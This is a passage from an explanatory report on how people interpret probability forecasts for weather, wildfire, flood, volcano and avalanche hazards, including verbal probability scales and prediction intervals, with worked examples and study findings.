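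The students' mistake was partly understandable. The National Weather Service defines the percentage as the chance of rain at any given point, but *Not as gloomy as we thought* describes it as mainly the share of simulations in which at least 1 mm of rain falls anywhere in the area, and notes that agencies do not all calculate it in the same way. The two chances can differ widely. If a shower is certain to hit exactly one of three valleys, each equally likely, the chance of rain somewhere in the area is 100%, but the chance in any one valley is 33%.

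Fire forecasts have the same ambiguity. Suppose a fire enters a town in 300 of 1,000 simulations but reaches a particular house in only 60. "A 30% chance that the fire will reach the town" and "a 6% chance that it will reach your house" are both correct. The household with horses in the earlier example had an action threshold of 25%. It would leave if it applied the town's figure to its own house, but stay if it saw the figure for the house.

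Forecasters must also specify the event they are forecasting. The USGS's daily fire forecast gives the chance that a small fire will grow beyond 500 acres, not the chance that any given place will burn. The forecast cone on a hurricane map shows the probable path of the storm's centre, not the extent of its wind and flooding.

### When within the period

People who read a forecast of "a 40% chance of an eruption in the next week" tend to think the eruption is more likely towards the end of the week. Ripberger and colleagues cite studies by Doyle and colleagues (2014) and McClure and colleagues (2015) that found this pattern among both experts and non-experts. Given a chance for a whole week, people on average thought the event was more likely on Friday than on Monday.

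Doyle and colleagues used volcanic eruption forecasts that covered periods of less than a week. In earlier research on ten-year forecasts, writing "within the next" instead of "in the next" had reduced the bias, but this change did not help with the shorter periods.

If the risk is constant, the bias is in the wrong direction. Let *d* be the chance of an eruption on any one day, given that none has happened yet. The chance of seven days without an eruption is (1 − *d*)<sup>7</sup>. For a 40% chance over the week, this must equal 60%, so *d* is about 7%. The first eruption then has about a 7% chance of coming on the first day but only about 4.5% on the seventh, because it may already have happened by then.

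Some people may confuse the chance of an event *on* a day with the chance of it *by* that day. The chance that a volcano will have erupted by Friday is higher than the chance that it will have erupted by Monday, even if Friday is no more dangerous than Monday. A person who confuses the two may think there is time to wait.

Fire danger is rarely constant from day to day. Suppose strong winds on Monday give a fire a 30% chance of reaching a house, and the chance over the whole week is 40%. If the fire doesn't reach the house on Monday, the chance that it will do so in the other six days combined is only about 14%. A household that expects the danger to build up slowly would prepare too late. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing a figure for each day along with the total.

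Readers also cannot work out the chance for part of a period from the chance for the whole period alone. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote an Italian website's warning that the chance of rain for a whole day and region differs from the chance for one morning in part of that region. Similarly, a family cannot work out from a three-day forecast alone whether it can safely spend tonight at home.

### From one year to thirty

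For decisions about where to live or how to build, the relevant period is years or decades. Let *p* be the chance of an event in one year. The chance of a year without it is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one event is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 26%, chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts a 30-year period with two events twice.

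Flood agencies often express the annual chance as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance is still 1% the year after one happens, though the name makes such floods sound regularly spaced. Over a century, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

First Street, a US non-profit research group, rates the wildfire risk of individual properties by their 30-year chances. Its release, reprinted as CleanTechnica's *First Street Foundation Wildfire Model*, divides properties into five categories. Axios' *Where homes will face the most wildfire risk in next 30 years* points out that 30 years is the length of a typical mortgage. The last column of the table below converts the top of each category into an equivalent annual chance, using the formula above.

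| Rating | Chance of a wildfire over 30 years | Properties | Annual chance at the top of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under 1% | 49.4 million | 0.03%, about 1 in 3,000 |
| Moderate | 1–6% | 20.2 million | 0.2%, about 1 in 500 |
| Major | 6–14% | 6 million | 0.5%, about 1 in 200 |
| Severe | 14–26% | Nearly 3 million | 1%, about 1 in 100 |
| Extreme | Over 26% | About 1.5 million | No upper limit |

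The line between severe and extreme wildfire risk is a 1% annual chance, the same as for a 100-year flood. A homeowner could find "extreme" alarming and "once in a hundred years" reassuring without noticing that they can describe the same odds. The extreme category is also broad. A property with a 2.7% annual chance has a 56% chance over 30 years, but it gets the same rating as one with a 27% chance over the same period.

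The conversion assumes a constant annual chance, whereas First Street's figures account for climate change. Its model simulates fires millions of times, first with weather from 2011 to 2020 and then with temperature, humidity and rainfall adjusted to conditions expected in 2052. It leaves winds unchanged because predictions of future wind are very uncertain.

When the chance changes from year to year, the 30-year figure is calculated by multiplying each year's chance of escaping and subtracting the result from 1. A property whose annual chance rises steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% has about the same 30-year chance, 26%, as one that stays at 1%. But its risk today is half as high, which matters to someone who plans to sell in five years.

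### Whether a longer period informs or alarms

The same risk feels greater when it is stated over a longer period. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people who read about a flood risk over 30 years perceived more danger than those who read about it over one year. Japan publishes the chances of earthquakes over 30 years.

Ratings of perceived danger cannot show which group understood the risk better. The 30-year chance is higher, and people who see only 1% may not realise how much the yearly risk adds up. People who see 26% may forget that it covers three decades.

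The right period depends on how long the protective action lasts. Suppose a household can spend $4,000 on changes to its house that will last 30 years and would prevent $40,000 of damage in a fire, so its action threshold is 10%. Because the household pays once for 30 years of protection, it should compare that threshold with the 30-year chance of fire, which is 26% if the annual chance is 1%. Comparing it with the annual chance would make the work look like a waste of money. Ignoring interest and the possibility of a second fire, the work prevents an expected loss of $10,400. The annual chance is the right one for an insurance policy that the household renews every year, but neither figure is much use for deciding whether to evacuate tonight.

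People may also perceive the same chance differently when it is given as a return period rather than a percentage, although the closest evidence comes from medicine. Ripberger and colleagues cite a study in which pregnant women perceived a risk as higher when it was written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 100, than as an equivalent ratio with larger numbers, such as 10 in 1,000. The format did not affect how well the women understood the risk. Ripberger and colleagues also cite evidence that people are especially likely to misinterpret percentages for rare events, which is a reason to give the annual and the 30-year chance together.

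Forecasters can also present long-term risk by treating the event as certain and only its date as uncertain. Ripberger and colleagues report that this increased perceived risk and support for protective decisions. It suits a hazard that will eventually happen, such as a given amount of sea-level rise. It would be false for a house with a 26% chance of a wildfire in 30 years, because there will most likely be no wildfire there in that period.

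### Burned ground and lost houses

First Street's model divides the country into squares 30 metres across and estimates the chance that each will burn in a given year. This burn probability is not the chance of losing a house. The model separately records the length of the flames and the relative number of embers that land in each square. It treats houses as fuel so that simulated fires can spread through neighbourhoods, not to predict which houses will be destroyed.

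The chance that a fire front destroys a house is the chance that the fire reaches it multiplied by the chance that the house is then lost. If a property has a 26% chance of burning over 30 years, and half of such fires would destroy the house, the chance of losing the house is 13%. If a fire-resistant roof and cleared vegetation cut the losses to one fire in five, that chance falls to about 5%. The burn probability for the land may still be 26%, so an owner who looks only at that figure will think the work achieved nothing.

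Embers can ignite a house from some distance even if the fire never crosses the surrounding ground, so the chance of losing a vulnerable house could be higher than this calculation suggests. Axios notes that First Street's estimates of fire intensity could help owners decide whether to change the roof or clear nearby vegetation. Property listings, however, reduce the model's results to a score from 1 to 10, which does not state an event or a period.

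### How homeowners judge their own risk

Homeowners' perception of their wildfire risk is only weakly related to their modelled risk. Ohio State University's *Risk of extreme weather and beliefs influence homeowners' risk mitigation action* reports an August 2022 survey of 1,102 US homeowners. They rated the risk to themselves and their homes from 11 kinds of event, and the researchers compared these ratings with First Street's modelled risk scores. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation for wildfire was 0.11, so modelled risk accounted for about 1% of the variation in perceived risk. The correlation was 0.12 for floods and 0.17 for heat. It was higher, at 0.49, between wind scores and the perceived risk of hurricanes.

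The wildfire figure probably understates what owners know. The researchers had scores only for zip codes, so they could not tell whether someone lived beside a forest or in the middle of town. A national sample also includes few people at high risk, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, survey respondents in riskier areas were no more fearful than others that extreme weather or a natural disaster would damage their home in the next three years. Overall, 45% were very or extremely fearful.

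Despite weak perception of the risk, owners in fire-prone areas had taken more steps to protect their homes. Flood, heat and wind scores did not predict action. Income was the strongest predictor. As reasons for not acting, 36% cited the expense of trimming trees and 65% the expense of retrofitting the house with stronger materials. Stating the probability more clearly will not help owners who already want a new roof but cannot afford one.

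In *Perceptions of parcel-level wildfire risk differ between homeowners and trained assessors*, Wallace, Webster and colleagues (2026) compared trained assessors' inspections of individual properties in 38 communities in the western United States with survey answers from the properties' owners. Owners generally rated their overall risk lower than the assessors did. According to USGS (2026), a 2015 study had found the same gap in one Colorado community.

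Owners and assessors often disagreed about what was on the property. Owners also gave too little weight to things they could change, particularly building materials and defensible space, the area around a house where owners keep vegetation thin. An owner may know that the house has a wooden deck but not realise how much the deck adds to the risk. These findings suggest that a burn probability alone leaves out information that owners need. Wallace and colleagues compared two sets of judgements about a property's features, so their results do not show how well owners understand a percentage.

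In an experiment in western Colorado, Meldrum, Brenkert-Smith and colleagues (2021, *Would you like to know more?*) found that sending owners a rating for their own property can change what they do next. They sent 4,564 households letters with different combinations of information about the risk to the community, the property and the neighbours' properties. Each letter invited the household to visit a personalised website, and 13% did so.

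Telling owners their own rating raised website visits by about 5 percentage points for the highest-risk properties and lowered them by about 6 points for lower-risk ones. The letters therefore directed attention towards the properties that needed it most, although some of the owners who lost interest may still have had useful work to do. In the lowest-risk communities, information about the property raised the overall response by more than 10 points. Telling owners that their neighbours' properties averaged low or moderate risk raised it by 6 points. Meldrum and colleagues measured only website visits, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone cleared vegetation or replaced a roof.

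## Choosing words, numbers or both

After an agency has specified the event, place and period of a forecast, it has to choose whether to express the chance in words, numbers or both. A verbal probability is a word or phrase, such as "likely" or "a small chance", that stands for a probability. Organisations that prefer words often publish a scale that assigns each term a range of numbers, so that all their authors use the terms consistently.

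The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has the best-known scale. It uses "virtually certain" for a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90% and "likely" above 66%. "About as likely as not" covers 33–66%. The lower terms are "unlikely" (under 33%), "very unlikely" (under 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%). The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". *Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the IPCC has a separate scale of confidence, which describes the amount of evidence and how far experts agree.

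Other organisations use different probability ranges for the same words. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, compares the IPCC's scale with those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). NATO would call an event with a 62% chance "likely", while the IPCC and EFSA would call it "about as likely as not". In medicine, one health authority recommended calling any risk above 1% "high", while students and doctors took "high risk" to mean about 40–50%.

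### How readers translate the IPCC's words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the scale as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 people through a University of Illinois newsletter and showed them 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

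One group saw only the words. A second could also open the IPCC's scale at any time by clicking a button. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each word, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one within it. The table gives the median best estimates for the first two groups combined and for the last two combined.

| Term | IPCC range | No numbers in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
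|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences contained no numbers, readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Some of that confusion may come from double negatives in several of the sentences. One stated that it was very unlikely that heatwaves would not continue to become more frequent.

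Printing the range beside the word cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put some of the terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. A scale that people had to press a button to see helped only slightly.

When the range printed with "likely" was narrow, the values readers considered possible spanned 19 percentage points, compared with 32 for the full IPCC range. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the word but fitting the range to the evidence, such as "likely (66–85%)" for one event and "likely (80–90%)" for another.

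### Where to put the numbers

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) compared more ways of supplying the numbers. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports. The US intelligence scale gives its terms ranges that do not overlap, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". One group saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the whole scale, a third could hover over a term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after each term.

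Participants gave a lowest, highest and best estimate for each statement. To measure how far each person's range overlapped the official one, Wintle and colleagues divided the width the two ranges shared by the total span they covered. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points (5–15%) of a 19-point span (1–20%), an overlap of 53%. Ranges that do not meet get a negative score.

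| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets brought readers closest to the intended meaning by a wide margin. The link and the hovering feature did little, partly because only about half of the people who had them used them. Those who clicked the link did so for an average of two of the eight statements. Even among people who used these features at least once, the overlap with the intended meaning was only 44% for the link and 49% for hovering. An agency that explains "likely" on a separate web page should therefore expect most readers to rely on their own definition.

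The test gave the bracketed ranges an advantage, because participants who saw them could answer correctly by copying them. The results show that these participants noticed the numbers and mostly accepted them, but not that they would make better decisions. Estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" also varied more than those for the positive terms. Wintle and colleagues cite another, easily applied finding that readers' estimates are less drawn to the middle when a range shows both ends ("0–33%") than when it shows only one ("<33%").

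### Forecasters who disagree about "likely"

Using a scale assumes that forecasters agree on what its words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in Scotland. European avalanche services rate regional danger on five levels, from low to very high. The official descriptions of the levels include phrases such as "triggering is possible" and "triggering is likely", without numbers.

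In spring 2021 the researchers surveyed users of the Scottish Avalanche Information Service's forecasts, most of whom had more than five winters' experience. Respondents gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of the terms "possible", "likely" and "very likely". Depending on the group, the number was a percentage chance, a degree of certainty or a count of avalanches on 100 slopes. Nineteen of the service's 24 active forecasters answered the same question, all as a count per 100 slopes.

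| Term | Users' average, all formats | Users' average, per 100 slopes | Forecasters' average, per 100 slopes | Forecasters' lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 35 | 28 | 23 | 2 and 50 |
| Likely | 59 | 50 | 48 | 8 and 64 |
| Very likely | 79 | 72 | 72 | 28 and 90 |

Individual answers varied widely, even though the averages suggest that users and forecasters understand each other well. Users' estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%, and 10 of the 19 forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. One forecaster might use "likely" for a slope with an 8% chance of avalanching while another might reserve it for a 64% chance, so a skier who had learned what the first meant would misread the second.

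Some of the low figures are due to how the researchers asked the question. Among users who answered in slopes, 54% also put "likely" at 50% or less, compared with 18% of those who gave a percentage chance and 16% of those who gave a degree of certainty. Forecasters might have given higher numbers in another format. But they all answered the same question, so the format cannot explain why their answers differed so much.

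A written standard for describing uncertainty does not guarantee consistent use. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the panel's framework inconsistently in its fifth major assessment.

Ebert and colleagues also asked how likely a person crossing a large, steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each danger level. The users' median answers were 5%, 22%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the forecasters' were 2%, 17%, 50%, 74% and 90%. Both sets are far too high. Switzerland has about 10 deaths per million days of ski touring. If people trigger 100 avalanches for every death and cross one avalanche slope a day, they trigger 1,000 avalanches per million slopes crossed, or 0.1%. Another estimate for the middle level, "considerable", is no more than about 1% for a fresh slope crossed without precautions. The survey accepted only whole numbers, which ruled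 out 0.1%, but few people chose figures close to it.

Respondents also underestimated how much the danger grows from one level to the next. Official guidance describes the increase as exponential, with each level multiplying the danger. Users' average estimate roughly doubled between "moderate" and "considerable", but Swiss tracking and accident data suggest that the risk quadruples. Only about a tenth of users and a fifth of forecasters gave answers in which each increase was larger than the last.

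Given these results, avalanche services have no good word for the chance that a person will trigger an avalanche. At the "high" danger level, that chance is perhaps 10–20% on a given slope. "Likely" exaggerates it, but "unlikely", though correct on most scales, would be irresponsible for something that can kill. On a more ordinary day, people might ignore the danger if they were given only a figure of 1%. Ebert and colleagues suggest describing how easily a skier could set off an avalanche, or how much higher the chance is than yesterday. Both would avoid the misleading word, but a reader who doesn't know yesterday's chance cannot compare "ten times higher than yesterday" with an action threshold.

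### Severe events and rare events

The probability that people infer from a word also depends on the outcome it describes. In Harris and Corner's (2011) experiments on environmental risks, readers took a phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe than when it was more neutral (reported in Milne, Glendining and colleagues, 2015, *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*).

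One explanation is that speakers often soften bad news to be polite. Teigen gives the example of doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, so someone who hears that a fire will "possibly" reach the town may reasonably assume the chance is higher than the word suggests.

Rarity has the opposite effect. Earlier research cited by Ebert and colleagues found that people assign a lower number to "likely" when the event is rare. Wildfires, avalanches and eruptions are both severe and rare, so an agency cannot easily predict whether readers will raise or lower the number.

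### When "unlikely" sounds like "never"

Another problem with "unlikely" is that many people apply it to outcomes the forecast does not include. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues showed 481 UK residents a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, then asked them to complete a statement by choosing an amount. Among participants whose statement contained "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model had predicted, compared with 11% of those whose statement contained "there is a small possibility".

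Most participants (86%) answered all three questions about the graph correctly, and they chose impossible amounts as often as the rest, so misreading the graph does not explain these choices. When asked for a number, participants put "unlikely" at 24% on average, slightly higher than "a small possibility" at 19%, so they did not think it meant zero. A fire agency that calls a river crossing "unlikely" because the fire crossed in 200 of 1,000 simulations could therefore leave people thinking that it crossed in none of them.

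The two phrases also direct attention differently. In the same experiment, participants completed a sentence about a possible flood by choosing a reason. After "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the distance from the river, compared with 20% after "a small possibility". Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

Directionality can change decisions. Teigen describes a study in which people advised a woman with migraine on a new treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when there was said to be "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when this was described as "quite uncertain", although people took both phrases to mean about 30–35%. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability".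 In their own experiment with 802 people, however, the wording of a forecast of 3°C of warming did not affect how concerned people felt.

Adding a number does not always solve the problem, and the order matters. *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) compared the word alone, the number alone and the two together in either order. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the end of the range whenever "unlikely" came first, even when "20%" followed it. Putting the number first nearly eliminated the effect. Readers seem to give most weight to whichever comes first.

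Jenkins, Harris and Lark then tested how people judge an expert when the unlikely event occurs. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, that it had a 20% likelihood of doing so, or a combination of the two. The lava then went further. The expert lost credibility in every format, but lost most with the word alone and least with the number alone, which did significantly better than "unlikely (20% likelihood)". Participants judged the forecast itself similarly, rating the word-only version the most incorrect. An agency that issues many 20% forecasts will regularly see the unlikely event occur.

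### The case for words

Advocates of words argue that they are easier to produce than numbers. A doctor can say that a patient probably has flu without defending a figure of 70%. Words also demand little numeracy. The experiments above count against the advocates' further claim that words are easier to understand, at least if understanding means knowing what the writer had in mind. Words feel easy because people rarely discover that others read them differently, which Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication".

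People's preferences only partly favour words. Speakers tend to prefer words, while listeners prefer numbers, although that preference weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely. Milne and colleagues asked 64 professional users of UK farm-emission estimates to judge six formats. In each of four tasks, between 40 and 51 of them said the IPCC's words gave too little information. "About as likely as not" irritated them most, and they usually took it to mean more than 50%. Yet only 6% liked plain probabilities best, compared with 10% for words and 47% for box plots, which most of the research scientists already knew. For communicating with farmers, participants generally chose words or shaded bars. Several asked for numbers beside the words.

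The strongest argument for using words is that they can be more honest than numbers. A probability given to two decimal places, or even a round 20%, can suggest that someone calculated it when nobody did. Psychologists have proposed a "congruence principle", under which a message should be only as precise as the evidence allows. If experts have little more than a hunch, "possible" may seem more truthful than "20%".

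But readers still turn the word into a number, and the forecaster cannot control which one. The Scottish forecasters' answers for "possible" ran from 2 to 50, which is probably wider than most experts' real uncertainty about a particular slope. Budescu and colleagues make the same point about "very likely", since it is hard to believe that the IPCC meant anything below 70%. A range of probabilities can show openly how imprecise the experts' knowledge is. Where experts cannot defend even a wide range, it is more honest to say that they cannot estimate the chance than to use a word that looks like an estimate.

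Organisations can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" beside its verbal probabilities from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first because readers might think the figures were scientifically calculated, but they came to accept the practice. The head of the unit reported that people paid more attention to the judgements.

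Words convey advice more strongly than numbers. In the migraine study, people who saw only a numerical chance split 58% to 42% over the treatment, a much less decisive result than either phrase produced. The stronger effect of words is useful if the agency intends the advice, but dangerous if it chose "unlikely" only because the chance is below 33%.

Numbers can make people either more or less cautious than words do. Jenkins and colleagues cite a volcano study in which more people recommended evacuation when they saw figures such as 73–83% than when they saw words. They also cite a medical study in which people were more willing to take a drug when the probabilities of its side effects, 14% or less, were given as numbers, apparently because words made the risk seem greater. When the chance of a deadly fire is low, a number alone might therefore reassure people who ought to leave.

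### One wildfire warning in three forms

Suppose a fire agency estimates a 20% chance that a fire will reach a particular house by 8 p.m. on Saturday. The table gives three ways to tell the household and a likely misreading of each. The misreadings are inferences from the experiments on rain, climate and volcanoes, which did not test these wildfire messages.

| Form | Warning | Likely misreading |
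|---|---|---|
| Word | "The fire is unlikely to reach your house by 8 p.m. on Saturday." | The fire will not come, and if it does, the agency was wrong. |
| Number | "There is a 20% chance that the fire will reach your house by 8 p.m. on Saturday." | A fifth of the neighbourhood will burn, or 20% is too low to matter. |
| Number and word | "There is a 20% chance (unlikely) that the fire will reach your house by 8 p.m. on Saturday." | "Unlikely" means that the agency thinks the household can stay. |

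A household with an action threshold of 5% should leave no matter which version it receives. The third version puts the numerical chance first, but "unlikely" still suggests staying. The agency could replace "unlikely" with "a small chance", which draws attention to the possibility of the fire arriving, and add a separate sentence telling people to leave now if they need extra time.

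## Giving a range of outcomes

When forecasting a quantity, such as how high a river will rise or when a fire will reach a road, an agency can publish a prediction interval. For example, it might forecast an 80% chance that the river will crest between 46 and 52 feet. The stated probability, here 80%, is called the interval's coverage.

The 1997 outlook for Grand Forks gave two flood heights, 47.5 feet (according to the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*) and 49 feet, without stating how likely the crest was to fall between them. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, the lower figure assumed no further rain or snow and the higher one assumed an average amount. The crest reached 54.35 feet at East Grand Forks, more than five feet above the higher figure, although at other places along the river it came within a foot or two of the outlook. MPR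 News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) describes graffiti that residents left on their ruined homes, including "49 feet my A--". The article, published ten years after the flood, also referred to the outlook as a single "49-foot crest prediction".

### What an interval adds to a point forecast

People tend to expect a narrower range of outcomes when they see an interval along with a point forecast. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, ran three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Some saw only a point forecast, and others also saw an interval with 80% coverage. Those who saw the interval gave a narrower range when asked for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them.

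People given intervals were also more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. For example, two forecasts might both predict 36°F, one with an interval of 34–38°F and the other with 28–44°F. A freeze is unlikely under the first forecast because its whole interval is above freezing. The second interval includes 32°F, so a freeze warning is worth seriously considering. People in the experiments used the intervals in much this way, checking whether the temperature that mattered fell inside them.

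They could do this without being able to define an interval. Joslyn and Savelli (2021) review this research in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* and mention an earlier study in which most participants could not accurately explain an interval in their own words. They also cite Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) as further evidence that intervals improve decisions. That study and a later one found that numerical uncertainty helped people with a high-school education or less as much as it helped the college-educated.

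The closest evidence on arrival times comes from an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, also described in the 2021 review, in which people chose when to be at a bus stop. Those who saw the uncertainty made better choices than those who saw a single arrival time. One version showed an arrival time of 9 minutes, with about an 85% chance that the bus would take at least 7. A fire agency could use the same form, because a household that plans to leave needs to know the earliest likely arrival time and has little use for the latest. However, missing a bus is far less serious than leaving too late in a fire, and the participants did not have to decide under threat.

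### Taking the ends for the day's high and low

Savelli and Joslyn discovered the best-documented deterministic construal error by accident. They had drawn the interval as a bracket, with the best forecast in the middle and the limits at the ends. For a daytime high, it might show 38°F at the bottom, 41°F in the middle and 44°F at the top. A prominent key explained each number.

The bracket showed how far a single temperature might differ from its forecast, but 36% of people read it as a definite forecast of the day's high and the night's low. When asked for the most likely daytime high, they gave the top of the bracket instead of the middle, and for the most likely night-time low, they gave the bottom. This gave them the wrong point forecast, 44°F instead of 41°F, which affected their decisions about heat and freeze warnings.

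The researchers first assumed that they had drawn the interval badly, so they tried other designs.

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Bracket with a key | 36% made the error |
| Bracket with broken lines | About the same |
| Bar with blurred, transparent ends | About the same |
| Bracket reversed, with the best forecast on the left | About the same |
| Key placed inside the forecast | About the same |
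| Added line joining the day's high to the night's low | People still made the error |
| Best forecast with a plus-or-minus figure | People still made the error |
| Text alone | 94% identified the high and low correctly |

Standard advice is to show uncertainty with broken lines and blurred edges, but these had no effect in this study. The failure of the plus-or-minus format was the most surprising, because it showed only one temperature, the correct answer, and people had to add or subtract the margin to reach a wrong one.

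Only removing the bracket graphic worked. The text version stated an 80% chance that the daytime high would be between 38°F and 44°F (Joslyn and Savelli, 2022, *Corrigendum*). The bracket led to errors, and people who saw it made no better decisions overall than people who read the text.

Joslyn and Savelli offer two explanations. The first is that weather websites usually show a high and a low, so people expected to see them. The second, more general explanation is that thinking about one outcome takes less effort than thinking about several with different chances, and people may settle on the easier interpretation before they notice another. A picture may encourage this because it looks concrete and people think they already know what it shows, so they ignore the key. The wording may also matter, because people reading the sentence see "80% chance" and "daytime high" before either temperature,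 while people looking at the bracket can go straight to the numbers.

The 36% figure is specific to temperature, which has a daily high and low. A flood crest has no such daily pair, but someone might still read "46 to 52 feet" as the river's level today and its level at the peak. "The fire will arrive between 3 p.m. and 9 p.m." could be misread as saying that the fire will burn for six hours. The temperature experiments don't show how common such mistakes would be, but using a full sentence is an easy precaution against them.

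Professionals also make deterministic construal errors. In one study that Joslyn and Savelli describe, a third of the weather forecasters shown a chart of the chance of rain thought stronger reds meant more rain. Many people likewise think the hurricane forecast cone shows the size of the storm. Most experiments on graphics could not have detected this error because researchers told participants from the start that the graphic showed uncertainty.

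### What people imagine between the ends

An interval doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. For rainfall, temperature and many other quantities, the chances roughly follow a bell curve, with values near the middle much more likely than values near the ends. Someone who needs to know the chance of reaching a particular level inside the interval has to guess this shape.

In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) tested whether an interval's coverage affects what readers infer from it. They gave 200 psychology students the average annual rainfall of four invented towns, each with an interval of different coverage, and analysed 194 sets of answers. One town averaged 30 inches, with a 95% chance that any year's total would be within 12 inches of that. The margins for the other towns were 10 inches at 90% coverage, 7 inches at 75% and 5 inches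 at 60%. All four intervals described nearly the same bell curve, so a reader who interpreted them correctly would have drawn the same conclusions from each.

The students then estimated the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%. Rinne and Mazzocco worked out which shape best fitted each student's three estimates.

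| Coverage | Bell curve | Sharper peak | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| 75% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 90% | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| 95% | 20% | 32% | 48% |

When the interval had 95% coverage, nearly half the students answered as if every rainfall total in it were equally likely. They put the chance of a total within 6 inches of the average at roughly 48%, which was about 20 percentage points too low. With 60% or 75% coverage, estimates were fairly accurate on average.

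Wide intervals probably mislead readers because outcomes near the ends are so unlikely. Cutting the 12-inch margin to 10 inches makes the interval a sixth narrower but lowers the chance that it contains the outcome only from 95% to 90%. Readers who assume that this chance falls in proportion to the width will underestimate it for the narrower interval.

The students had less than 20 seconds for each answer, and each curve was fitted to only three estimates, so the classification of any one student is rough. The trend across the four intervals is still clear. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) lists a similar misreading of charts, in which people treat every point within an error bar as equally likely.

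Being good with numbers does not reliably prevent people from misjudging how likelihood is distributed within a range. In Rinne and Mazzocco's experiment, students with high scores on a maths test were less likely to imagine a distribution with too sharp a peak, but more likely to imagine a flat one. When the range had 95% coverage, 52% of the highest-scoring group imagined a flat distribution, compared with 35% of the lowest. An experiment by Tak and colleagues, reviewed by Joslyn and Savelli, found the opposite pattern for flatness. Most participants inferred something like a bell curve from pictures of an interval, but less numerate participants gave flatter estimates.

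### Wide ranges look less certain

Lower coverage also makes the interval narrower, which can make the forecaster seem more confident. A forecast that floodwater will spread 2–9 km is more likely to be right than a forecast of 4–7 km, because it includes the whole of the narrower range and more. But it is less precise, and many people take that as a sign that the forecaster doesn't know what will happen.

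In five experiments reported in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) asked 923 students and online workers in Britain, Norway and the United States to compare forecasts with wide and narrow intervals. For example, one imaginary team of climate scientists expected a temperature rise of 1.1–6.4°C by 2099 and another expected 2.2–5.4°C. In the four experiments that offered a third option, 45% of answers treated the narrow interval as more certain and 26% the wide one.

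People's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Løhre and colleagues asked which forecast conveyed more uncertainty, people largely chose the wide interval. When they asked which was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide interval, which was the only logical answer, and about a quarter chose the narrow one. Some of the rest probably called the two equal because that was the easiest answer. In the experiment that removed this option, a majority chose the wide interval.

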